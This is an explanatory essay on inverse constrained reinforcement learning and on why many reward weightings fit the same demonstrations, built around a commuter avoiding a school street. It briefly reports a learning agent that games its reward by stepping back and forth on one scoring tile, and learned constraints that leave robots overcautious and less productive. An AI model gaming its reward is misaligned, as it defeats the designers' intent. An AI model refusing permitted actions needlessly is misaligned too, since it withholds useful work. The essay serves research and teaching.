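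A commuter can take three routes to work. Based on travel times alone, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the school street, 0.3 to the main road and 0.1 to the ring road. On ten mornings she takes the main road eight times, the ring road twice and the school street never. If the school street is forbidden, the remaining 0.4 of the probability is rescaled to 1, so the main road rises to 0.75 and the ring road to 0.25. Each morning's demonstration becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together become 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely. Neither of the other routes can be forbidden, because she has used both.

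A single breach has the opposite effect. If she had taken the school street once, the bracket for that morning would be 0, and so would the whole product, whatever she did on the other nine. The driver who breached on 10 of 100 mornings had a penalty weight of about 6.2 minutes, but this method infers no constraint for her, or for someone who breaches once in a thousand trips. Scobee and Sastry acknowledged that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they hoped to relax this requirement later. Until then, somebody has to remove the lapses first. That is practical when the demonstrations come labelled as successes or failures, but whoever labels demonstrations for a moral rule would already need to know the rule. The method suits rules that people never break, but people sometimes break many of the rules they sincerely hold.

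Left unrestricted, a search for the most likely constraint always ends in the same place. Forbidding anything that nobody did can only raise the likelihood, so the best constraint forbids every action in every state that the demonstrations do not contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the constraint up from small pieces, each of which rules out a single state, a single action or a single feature:

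1. Start with no constraints and compute the behaviour that the nominal reward predicts.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, calculate the share of predicted trajectories that would violate it at least once.
3. Add the candidate with the largest share.
4. Recompute the predicted behaviour and repeat, until the next addition improves the fit by too little.

This search is greedy: it takes the best single step each time without revising earlier choices. Finding the best combination is hard, but a known result for problems of this type limits how far the greedy choice can fall short. After two rounds, the chosen pair removes at least three quarters as much probability as the best possible pair would, and the guaranteed share stays above about 63% for any number of rounds.

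The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the demonstrated one. If a candidate prohibition removes a share *p* of the current model's probability, every demonstration becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely, so the divergence falls by ln(1/(1 − *p*)). For the school street, the fall is ln 2.5, or 0.92. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, so a prohibition must remove at least 9.5% of the current model's probability.

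They chose this measure because, unlike the likelihood, it does not grow just because there are more demonstrations. The drawback is that it gives a thousand mornings no more weight than three. Suppose the commuter had taken the main road on all ten mornings. After forbidding the school street, the method would also forbid the ring road, since that removes another 25% of the probability and improves the fit by 0.29. It would do the same after three such mornings. Yet someone who avoids only the school street would, by chance, take the main road ten mornings in a row about one time in eighteen, and three in a row 42% of the time. Conversely, the method would still permit a route with a 9% probability under the model even if a million demonstrations avoided it.

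Both kinds of error occurred in the experiments. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 computer-generated demonstrations, the method correctly found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that agents heading for the bottom-right corner had little reason to make. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the behaviour closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

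Scobee and Sastry then used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They fitted the nominal reward to walks across the same space without the obstacle and divided the floor into cells one foot square. The method correctly located an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three empty cells. The data come from real human behaviour, but the inferred constraint is a physical obstacle that every walker had an obvious reason to avoid.

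### The multiplier

The methods that followed replaced the list of cells with a neural network, and they need a way to train a policy that keeps within a budget. The usual one turns the constraint back into a penalty. The *Lagrangian* of the constrained problem is

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − α)

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. For a fixed λ, maximising this is an ordinary problem with reward *r* − λ*c*, so in the commuting example λ plays the part of *w*, in minutes per breach. The difference lies in where the number comes from. In the last section it came from the demonstrator's behaviour, while here the algorithm sets it, raising λ when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when there is room to spare.

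Under a budget of zero breaches, the driver with one jammed morning in five should never use the school street. The penalty λ starts at 0 and rises after each round by 5 times the average number of breaches per day. At 0 she would breach every day, so λ rises to 5. She then breaches only on jammed mornings, an average of 0.2 times a day, so λ rises by 1 each round until it reaches 15. At that point the penalty equals the benefit of using the street in a jam, so she can stop breaching, and λ stops rising once she does. Within this task, a penalty of 15 or more gives the same policy as an absolute prohibition.

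They lead to different behaviour in a task with larger savings. A driver with a penalty of 100 minutes will breach the constraint to save 101. In the four-hour flood, when the school street saves 224 minutes, a driver with a multiplier of 15 would take it. The multiplier stopped at 15 because the original commute required no higher value. Under the maximum-entropy model, drivers sometimes breach the constraint even when the saving is smaller than the penalty, since choices are never certain. With beta at 1 and a penalty of 100, a driver offered a saving of 99 minutes would breach 27% of the time.

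A designer who wants the prohibition to hold in new environments must therefore transfer the cost *c* and the zero budget, and let the algorithm find a new λ for each task. Reusing *r* − λ*c*, or even λ alone, keeps a penalty that was large enough to prevent violations in the training environment but may be too small elsewhere.

### Learning the constraint and the policy in turn

Anwar and colleagues extended Scobee and Sastry's idea to robots whose states and actions vary continuously, where no one can list every candidate. A neural network ζ(*s*, *a*) takes over the list, giving values near 1 to permitted steps and near 0 to forbidden ones. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, a policy learns to earn as much nominal reward as it can under the current constraint, with the Lagrangian enforcing the budget. In the second, the network changes in the direction

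average of ∇ln ζ(τ) over demonstrations − average of ∇ln ζ(τ) over the policy's trajectories

where ζ(τ) is the product of ζ over the steps of a trajectory. This is again observed minus expected, as in the fitting loop for penalty weights. Steps that the policy takes and the demonstrators avoid become less permitted, so the policy has to find another way in the next round. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, which favours the fewest prohibitions that will explain the behaviour.

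Anwar and colleagues used a very small budget rather than zero, even though the method is meant for hard constraints. The network's output is always strictly between 0 and 1, so every trajectory has some cost and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero.

In one test, an agent was supposed to go clockwise round a track and earned 3 points for each marked tile it drove onto. When trained on the points alone, it stepped back and forth on a single tile. The method used demonstrations of proper laps to learn constraints that ruled this out. In two other tests, the simulated robots Half-Cheetah and Ant, which can move backwards more easily than forwards, had to stay out of the region more than 3 units behind the start. The method and an adapted version of the imitation method GAIL both matched the demonstrators in these two tests.

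The methods' results differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from the Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle. With the new method's constraints, both robots performed as well as an expert. Neither robot broke the rule with constraints from GAIL or a simple classifier, but both earned less than an agent that wasn't given the rule, apparently because those constraints ruled out too much. They would have scored perfectly on a count of violations, so any evaluation of a learned constraint also needs to measure what it forbids unnecessarily.

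This method and Scobee and Sastry's both use the trajectory model of 2008, so they share the weakness that the level-crossing example exposed. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaced that model with one based on causal entropy. Its method works on a finite list of states. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) aims to do the same for continuous problems. According to that paper, the running time of the 2021 method grows with the cube of the number of states.

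Baert and colleagues give each feature its own multiplier, which rises if the learner's policy accumulates more of that feature than the demonstrators did. The multiplier cannot fall below zero, so the method can discourage a feature but never reward one. Each step then has the value *r* − λ·φ, where *r* is the nominal reward, λ is the list of multipliers and φ is the list of features, which a neural network can also learn. MESC-IRL has the same form, a nominal reward minus a penalty.

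They tested how much causal entropy matters on a grid where, with a set probability, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its chosen action. As this probability rose, their method lost a little reward and committed slightly more violations, while two methods based on the older model deteriorated. On five simulated robots, performance depended heavily on the entropy coefficient, which is the inverse of the rationality parameter. At 0.0001, the learned policies committed no violations with three of the robots, while the swimmer violated the constraint in 0.2% of time steps and the inverted pendulum in 11%. The swimmer's figure was 33% with a coefficient ten times smaller and 12% with one ten times larger. A designer who did not know the true constraint could not have counted violations to choose the coefficient.

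Baert and colleagues also tested their method on a driving task built from recordings of real traffic on German motorways. The method outperformed the others by a wide margin, but the rules to be recovered did not come from the drivers. The benchmark's designers had chosen a minimum distance and a maximum speed arbitrarily, and the demonstrations came from an agent trained to obey them. Some recordings begin with the car already violating a rule, so no method could reduce the violation rate to zero. The result supports the method's handling of unpredictable traffic but does not show which rules German drivers follow.

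### Several tasks under one rule

Methods that use neural networks also tend to forbid every state the demonstrators did not visit. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the randomness of the learner's policy. A maximum-entropy policy gives every reachable state some probability, so it visits states that the demonstrators do not, and a constraint could explain each of these differences. For example, a method that has only seen a commuter drive to work may infer that the road to the swimming pool is forbidden.

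Kim and colleagues' remedy is to watch the same rule at work in different tasks. A person making toast and a person washing up have different goals, but neither breaks the plates. If the commuter also drives to the pool on Saturdays, the road there has to stay open. If the school street would be quicker on both trips and she avoids it on both, the evidence against it grows. The method assumes a known reward *r*ₖ for each task *k* and looks for one cost *c* that makes this sum as large as possible, while a separate learner for each task tries to make it small:

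Σₖ [value of the demonstrator's policy under *r*ₖ − λₖ*c*] − [value of the learner's policy under *r*ₖ − λₖ*c*]

The tasks share one cost function, but each has its own multiplier λₖ. The multiplier might need to be 15 minutes per breach for the ordinary commute and 224 for the flooded one, and both values can enforce the same prohibition.

Kim and colleagues prove that one task per state-action pair is enough to identify the constraint exactly, provided that no demonstrator's behaviour is a mixture of the others' and that the constraint keeps each demonstrator from doing something more rewarding. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, which has 81 cells and eight directions of movement, that would be 648 different demonstrators. Kim and colleagues call the condition strong and consider exact recovery a distraction in realistic problems.

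They instead offer a guarantee about behaviour. In the single-task version, the learner's policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator's and violates the true constraint at most slightly more, by a margin that shrinks with further training. This holds even if the learned constraint differs from the true one. This version sets the budget at the demonstrator's own amount of violation, so an occasional breach no longer rules out the constraint. As in apprenticeship learning, a robot could therefore be as careful with plates as its owner even if it has learned a constraint other than "do not break plates".

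The methods so far learn from whatever tasks the demonstrator happens to perform, whereas in active constraint learning the learner chooses what to observe next. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier method, by Amin and colleagues (2017), in which the learner must be able to choose tasks or question the expert while inferring what the tasks have in common. For the commuter, the most useful request would be a trip whose quickest route uses a road she has never taken. If she takes it, the road is permitted, and if she goes the long way round, the case for a prohibition becomes much stronger. Another drive to work would provide neither kind of evidence. Choosing tasks this way has a drawback when the rule is a moral one, because the most informative task is the one that gives the demonstrator the best reason to break it.

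### Does ordinary IRL do as well?

A method like Anwar and colleagues' nests three searches, for a constraint, a multiplier and a policy. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether designers could instead embed the constraint in the reward and use a classic IRL algorithm. Baert and colleagues had argued that they could not, because demonstrators may leave a state unvisited when it is forbidden or when it is unrewarding, and IRL does not distinguish the two. In their experiments, a GAIL-based method standing in for IRL earned the most reward on the grid and committed the most constraint violations.

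Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion. The multiplier appears only in the product λ*c*, so if every positive multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate, the search over *c* already includes the search over λ. For example, a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 15 gives the same reward and policy as a cost of 15 with no multiplier. The equivalence fails for a network like ζ, whose cost cannot exceed 1, so such a method needs a separate λ. Hugessen and colleagues prove that without the cap the two problems have the same solution. Baert and colleagues' argument is also much weaker here, because this form of IRL is given the nominal reward and learns only the cost, so it doesn't need a cost to explain why nobody visits a state that is merely unrewarding.

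Hugessen and colleagues compared plain IRL with the established ICRL method on five simulated robots with forbidden regions, training each method five times per robot for five million steps. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. Plain IRL violated the constraints less often than ICRL on all but one of the summary statistics, and it generally earned more reward, though the difference was not always significant. An improved version of IRL earned significantly more reward on all four statistics. Most of that gain came from a term that pushes the cost towards zero on demonstrated steps, which the designer can assume are safe.

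They also tested the methods on demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the rule. Earlier work had found that IRL failed on such data. The improved IRL method and the ICRL method both kept violations near zero. IRL earned more reward, but the difference was significant only at 20%. By contrast, a single violation reduces Scobee and Sastry's likelihood to zero.

Results in this comparison varied a good deal between runs, and the two sides trained the policy with different algorithms, which could account for part of the gap. Hugessen and colleagues therefore claim only that IRL is competitive, not that it is always better. They also note that the learned cost needs a new multiplier for each new task. Kim and colleagues make a related point about learning from several tasks at once, which is that plain IRL on the pooled data would lack their separate scaling for each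 task.

The equivalence is a problem for inferring moral constraints from behaviour, because a cost learned by either route is a penalty large enough to reproduce the demonstrations. It becomes a prohibition only if the designer sets its budget to zero in the next task.

### Learning without breaking the rule

During training, most of these methods let the learner try forbidden things, because it has to visit the places that demonstrators avoid before the constraint can rule them out. This is harmless in a simulator, but Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that it is unacceptable on many real systems. They also note that the leading method for learning from stored data still needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour.

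Their method, CF-KKT, learns only from safe demonstrations. It first uses them to model how the system responds to actions. It then applies the KKT conditions from inverse optimization, under which a demonstrator who passes up an available improvement must be constrained. Finally, it uses the model to generate small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treats the changed versions as examples of what is forbidden. For the driver who passes the school at exactly 30 km/h, the model would predict that driving at 35 saves 17 seconds over the kilometre. Since she could have saved that time but didn't, the method treats 35 as a violation, even though no car ever drove at that speed. In tests on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues report that CF-KKT inferred constraints more accurately and produced safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from stored data.

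Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, study what happens after a learner has strayed from safe behaviour. Methods like Anwar and colleagues' score a trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps. A trajectory of 100 steps that each score 0.99 therefore scores only 0.37, and one clearly unfamiliar step can bring the whole score close to zero. The resulting policy tends to be overcautious, and it gets no credit for returning to safety because the trajectory already counts as a failure. Yet a large enough reward can make a trajectory attractive even when some of its steps are as likely to be unsafe as safe.

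Their algorithm, SafeQIL, scores individual steps instead. The learner receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere. The algorithm also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the closest demonstrated one. A car that has turned into the school street by mistake therefore still gains by leaving at the next junction. Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL compares well with existing methods on tasks with increasingly complex constraints. But they do not try to recover the constraint itself, so a designer has no explicit rule to examine or dispute.

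CF-KKT produces a constraint that a designer can examine, but it requires complete trust in the demonstrator, because it assumes that she would have gone faster if she were allowed to. If a cautious driver passes the school at 25 because she dislikes speed, and the nominal reward counts only travel time, CF-KKT would infer a speed limit of 25.

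## Why do many weightings fit the same demonstrations?

A driver who passes a school at 25 km/h may be obeying a limit of 25, or she may just dislike speed. A thousand recordings of her doing this would fit both explanations as well as one does. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether enough data could single out one weighting. More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but when weights are not identifiable, it can't narrow the range of weights that fit to a single value.

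### Empty rewards and arbitrary units

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it passes any test that checks only whether the observed behaviour is optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward has the same problem. The maximum-entropy model removes this problem. With a reward of zero, it predicts that the driver takes each road half the time, and a record of 10 breaches in 100 mornings rules that out.

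Rescaling is also easy to deal with. For an optimal driver, it is enough to fix the weight of a minute at 1. In the maximum-entropy model, we also have to estimate the rationality parameter beta. If the driver breaches on 10% of mornings when the saving is 4 minutes, we can infer only that beta × (4 − *w*) is −2.2, which many pairs of beta and *w* satisfy. But if she also breaches on half the mornings when the saving is 9 minutes, *w* must be 9 and beta about 0.44. More varied choices on the same two roads therefore resolve this ambiguity, but not the other kinds.

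### Moving a penalty from one step to another

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell about *potential shaping*. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and shaping changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*:

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

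Shaping adds an amount to the reward when the demonstrator arrives in a state and, after discounting, subtracts the same amount at the next step. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

In this example, a delivery van is either outside a school street or inside it, and the discount factor is 0.9. The driver's true reward is −10 for entering and 0 otherwise. A potential of 0 outside and 10 inside turns it into the reward in the last column.

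| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait outside | 0 | 0 |
| Enter | −10 | −1 |
| Wait inside | 0 | −1 |
| Leave | 0 | −10 |

If the van enters, waits for one step and leaves, the true total is −10. The shaped total is −1 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10, which is also −10. The totals are equal however long the van stays, so drivers with these two rewards behave identically. Yet a designer would conclude from the weights that the first driver objects to entering a school street and the second mainly to leaving one.

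*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories, no estimator that uses only the recorded data can tell them apart, because the data have the same distribution under both.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose every school street in the driver's city is noisy and no other street is. She takes these streets only when they save her more than 8 minutes, so her total penalty for using them is 8 minutes. That penalty may be entirely for the school, entirely for the noise, or split between them in any proportion. Her choices depend only on the total, so we could estimate it more exactly by observing more choices, but we still couldn't determine the split.

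Now a new road opens beside a railway. It is noisy, has no school and would save 5 minutes. If the whole penalty was for the school, noise has a weight of 0 and a machine with her weights should take the road. If the whole penalty was for the noise, the machine should stay off the road, because the noise weight of 8 is greater than the 5 minutes saved. The recommendation changes when the noise weight passes 5, and we can't tell from her record whether it is above or below that. The noise weight may not even be a moral one, since she may just find noisy streets unpleasant.

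Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) state the general condition in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If some weighted combination of features has the same value for every option, the demonstrator's choices give no information about the weights in that direction. Here the combination is the number of schools minus the number of noisy streets, which is zero on every route she can take. When two features coincide often but not always, as values tend to in real route choices, only the exceptions show how the weight is divided between them.

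Situations that the demonstrator never meets are a more extreme case. If her city has no street past a hospital, her behaviour fits any penalty for using such a street, whether 0 or 1,000, equally well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both this problem and the previous one: in a fixed environment, a maximum-entropy demonstrator's behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for events that have zero probability under her policy.

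### What remains under each model of the demonstrator

Rewards can also differ in how they divide a penalty among the possible results of one action. Suppose a driver who turns into the school street has an even chance of meeting children on the road, and can't tell beforehand whether they will be there. A penalty of 10 when children are there and 0 when they are not averages 5, the same as a penalty of 5 every time. Skalse and Abate call this difference *S*′-*redistribution*. The reward for particular outcomes changes, but the expected reward of each action stays the same.

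With these definitions, they work out exactly what stays ambiguous for the three usual models of a demonstrator. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which chooses turn by turn, comes from Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, and the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator comes from the 2010 version of Ziebart's method.

| Demonstrator | What stays ambiguous | What complete data still settle in the same environment |
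|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | Potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Which policies are best |

For the optimal demonstrator, the ambiguity is much larger. Pick any number ψ(*s*) for each state. A reward *R*₂ then fits if it satisfies

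E[*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *S*′) + γψ(*S*′)] ≤ ψ(*s*)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the true reward. The demonstrator must also use every optimal action when several tie. If she always breaks ties the same way, her behaviour doesn't even settle which policies are best.

Both *w* = 5 and *w* = 14 make it best for the driver to use the school street only on jammed mornings, but they rank her other two policies differently. At *w* = 5, her average reward is −20.2 for the best policy, −21 for always taking the school street and −22.2 for always taking the main road. At *w* = 14, the averages are −22.0, −30 and −22.2. If the radio stops reporting traffic, she can no longer reserve the school street for jams and must always take one road or the other. A machine with *w* = 5 would then use the school street every day, and one with *w* = 14 would never use it. A driver who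 sometimes makes mistakes would have revealed the ranking, because she makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

### When the ambiguity matters

A machine can safely use any of these rewards if it will work in the environment where it learned, with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the two noisy models, every candidate ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. They also prove that, for the optimal model, every candidate has the same best policies as the true reward if the demonstrator shows all her optimal actions. Both results assume that the demonstrator behaves as the model specifies, a condition Skalse and Abate call unrealistic.

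The guarantee ends when the environment changes. In the school holidays the chance of meeting children might fall to 10%, which lowers the average penalty for meeting them to 1 while the flat penalty stays at 5. With a 4-minute saving, machines optimising the two rewards would then take opposite roads. Skalse and Abate prove a much stronger result, using a measure of the difference between two rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and tracks how much a machine could lose by optimising one when the other is true. After any change in the dynamics, however small, the rewards that fit the old data include some that differ by 1, the maximum.

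With an extreme redistribution, a tiny change in the chance of meeting children can turn the average penalty into a bonus. A penalty of 1,005 minutes for meeting children and a bonus of 995 for not meeting them also average to a penalty of 5 when the chance is 50%. At 49%, they average to a bonus of 15. A designer can discard this candidate, because nobody values driving past an empty school at 995 minutes. The theorem is therefore a reason to restrict the candidates, but a much weaker guide to what happens to a model with two or three sensible features.

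A change in the discount factor has the same effect through potential shaping. Suppose the delivery van earns a known reward of 5 for each delivery, received on entering the school street. At a discount factor of 0.9, both rewards in the table keep it outside, since each visit carries a penalty of 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, the van would still stay outside under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, it would gain 5 and lose 1 on entering, then lose 1 at every further step, but those later losses total only 1 after discounting. It would therefore gain 3 by entering and never leaving.

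Many models assign reward to a state and an action, regardless of the result. In these models, potential shaping can also fail when the dynamics change. Suppose traffic wardens start moving waiting vans out of the street. Under the shaped reward, the van would enter, take a penalty of 1 for waiting and let the wardens move it out, avoiding the penalty of 10 for the action of leaving. It would gain about 3 per visit, but under the true reward it would still lose 5.

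Amin and colleagues' test for harmless ambiguity is stricter than Skalse and Abate's. Amin and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent only if the same policies are optimal under both in every possible task, and they prove that this holds only when the rewards differ by a constant. A designer who wants to use a person's weight on schools in another city has to meet this stricter standard.

### Constraints add their own ambiguity

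Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of the usual ICRL problem: the learner knows the constraint and has to infer the reward. Their simplest example has two actions, the second worth 2 more than the first. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would choose the second 88% of the time, but a constraint limits her to 75%, so she chooses it 75% of the time. A method that ignores the constraint infers a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. With a method that includes the constraint, any difference of at least ln 3 fits, because a demonstrator with a stronger preference for the second action would still choose it 75% of the time. Without the constraint, she would choose it 88% of the time, but the first method would still predict 75%.

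The same thing happens whenever a constraint is active, meaning that the demonstrator is right at its limit. Her behaviour shows that she would like to go further, but not how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for models like maximum entropy, a learned reward carries over to all small changes in the dynamics and all changes in the constraint limits only if the data identify it up to a constant. Identifying it that precisely is impossible when the reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state.

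They also give a condition that makes it possible. The reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features, and no combination of those features may look like potential shaping, a safety cost or a mixture of the two. A designer who knows the dynamics and the constraints can check this by comparing the ranks of matrices. Meeting the condition settles the total reward of each situation in the model, but it doesn't separate school from noise, because the second of two features with identical values adds nothing to the rank. The total would therefore be right everywhere in the old city but still undecided for the new road.

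They tested the condition on a grid of 36 cells with two constrained areas and a reward in two cells, giving the learner the demonstrator's exact behaviour. The condition held with 20 features, one for each boundary cell, but not with 36, one for every cell. They then removed the constraints and measured how much total value the learned reward lost. When the inference had included the constraints, the loss was practically zero with 20 features and 0.0017 with 36. When it had ignored them, the loss was 0.29 with 20 features and 0.59 with 36. In the original environment, those last two rewards had lost 0.10 and 0.01 respectively, so a better fit in training did not mean better transfer.

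For the ordinary ICRL problem, with a known reward and an unknown constraint, Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give up on recovering a single constraint. They describe the *feasible constraint set*, which contains every cost function that makes the expert's policy optimal while forbidding as little as possible. They sort actions into three groups:

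- An action that the expert takes must cost no more than her behaviour costs on average from that state.
- An action that she never takes, although it would earn more reward, must cost more than that.
- An action that she never takes and that would earn no extra reward needs no additional cost.

Suppose a commuter always takes the 20-minute main road and never the 16-minute school street or the 25-minute ring road. The school street must have a positive cost, but 1 and 1,000 both fit her trips. With a budget of zero, the difference doesn't matter because either cost forbids the street. The ring road stays permitted because her trips can be explained without forbidding it. That is a convention about parsimony, and her trips give no reason to think she would accept the ring road if the main road closed.

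The general formula for a cost in the set is

*c* = *A*ζ + (*E* − γ*P*)*V*

where *A* is the reward gained or lost by departing from the expert's action, ζ sets the size of the penalty, *E* copies each state's value to all its actions, *P* holds the transition probabilities and *V* is the expected future cost from each state. For a hard constraint, *V* is zero. For a constraint with a positive budget, the second term has the same form as potential shaping, so a designer can't tell from the demonstrations which step carries the cost. Yue and colleagues also have to assume in that case that the expert never randomises.

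### The maximum-entropy answer

Maximum-entropy fitting returns one set of weights but doesn't remove this ambiguity. The principle selects among distributions over trajectories, and every split of the 8 minutes gives the same distribution. All the splits therefore have the same entropy and likelihood, so something else must determine which one the fitting returns.

The starting point of the fit often determines which weighting the machine learns. The school and the noise have the same observed and expected counts, so the fitting loop raises both weights by equal amounts. If both weights start at zero, they end at 4 and 4, and the machine takes the road by the railway. If the school starts at 6 and noise at 0, they end at 7 and 1. The units also matter. If the designer records each noisy street as 10 units of noise instead of 1 and both weights start at zero, noise accounts for about 7.9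 of the 8 minutes, and the machine avoids the new road. The driver's behaviour is the same in each case, so the difference comes from choices the designer may not have thought about. A preference for small squared weights has the same effects as starting at zero.

There is also a more general reason for caution. *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula for every reward that is consistent with a maximum-entropy policy π:

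*r*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = ln πₜ(*a*|*s*) − γE[νₜ₊₁(*s*′)] + νₜ(*s*)

Any function ν that is zero at the end gives a reward that fits. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. For the driver who breaches on 10 of 100 mornings, that means −2.3 for the school street and −0.1 for the main road. This reward reproduces her record perfectly but has no term for minutes or breaches. Any policy that gives every action some probability has such a reward, so when the reward is unrestricted, a perfect fit is no evidence that the reward is hers. When the reward is restricted to a short list of features, it can fail to fit, so a good fit is some evidence that the list is adequate. But it doesn't show how to divide a penalty between features that always occur together.

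### Observing more tasks and environments

The most direct remedy is to observe the demonstrator in other tasks. Amin and colleagues divide the reward into a personal part that stays the same in every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and a known part that belongs to the task, such as parking the car.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can identify the personal reward by repeated halving. For the driver with *w* between 4 and 15, the first trip would offer a saving of 9.5 minutes, and her choice would rule out half the range. Seven trips would narrow the range to about five seconds. Amin and colleagues run this search for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are. The result requires a demonstrator who always acts optimally and a learner who can set any task. To separate the weights of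 the joint features, someone would have to give the driver a noisy street with no school, because no change to the savings on her existing streets would separate them.

More often the learner has to take the tasks that come. In Amin and colleagues' version of this, the learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human shows the right one only when the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of possible weights, that contains every weighting still consistent with the demonstrations. It acts on the weights at the centre. Each mistake rules out one side of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses what is left in a smaller one. For *d* weights scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

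2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε)

which is of order *d*² log(*d*/ε). With two weights and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes, and with ten weights it is about 1,065. In the worst case no method can make fewer than some multiple of *d* log(1/ε). If the human can show only single trajectories and not complete policies, the bound grows by a further factor of roughly 1/ε².

This guarantee limits surprises but doesn't ensure that the learner recovers the weights. If the learner never encounters a noisy street without a school, it never learns how to divide the 8 minutes and doesn't need to. If it does encounter one, it may get the first one wrong. A 3-minute misjudgement about noise is acceptable, but a first mistake about a serious moral matter could do great harm, and the bound counts every mistake above ε equally. The guarantee also requires a human who is watching and notices the mistakes.

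Different dynamics can help in the same way as different tasks. Observing drivers in term time and in the holidays would separate the penalty for meeting children from the flat penalty for using the street. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quantifies how different two environments need to be. In each environment, some changes to the reward don't affect expert behaviour, so demonstrations can't reveal them. Demonstrations from two environments leave undetected only the changes that affect behaviour in neither. The paper measures the angles between the two environments' sets of undetectable changes. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. The larger the second angle, the better a reward learned from experts in both environments transfers to a new one. *Inferring Transferable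 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these angles to set up an experiment with several sets of environments. In some sets, rewards transfer about equally well between all pairs, while in others they transfer much better between some pairs than others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related proof from 2022 that the reward transfers even without full identification if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

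All of this assumes that the weights stay the same while the environment changes, which is close to what economists call an exclusion restriction. If drivers care less about the rule itself during the holidays, the assumption fails, and their choices look the same as those of people who only ever cared about meeting children.

### Restricting the candidates in advance

A designer who can't vary the environment can rule out some rewards by assumption. Economists often do this with a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action in each state at zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls the resulting reward a unique representative of the equivalent rewards. For the van, setting both kinds of waiting to zero recovers the true reward, with its penalty of 10 for entering. But this works only because the driver is indifferent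 to waiting inside. If the shaped reward in the table had been the true one, the same normalisation would have wrongly returned the same penalty for entering.

Sparsity, the assumption that most weights are zero, also favours the van's true reward, which has one non-zero entry where the shaped one has three. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid, limiting the sum of the absolute weights brought the learned reward much closer to the truth than limiting the sum of their squares. They attribute this to sparsity, and only two of the true reward's 36 cells were non-zero. On the joint features, the same limit cannot distinguish between the splits, because 8 + 0, 4 + 4 and 0 + 8 have the same sum. Choosing the fewest non-zero weights would exclude the mixed splits but leave a tie between all school and all noise, which differ most on the new road. It would also exclude a driver who cares about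 both, as many people presumably do.

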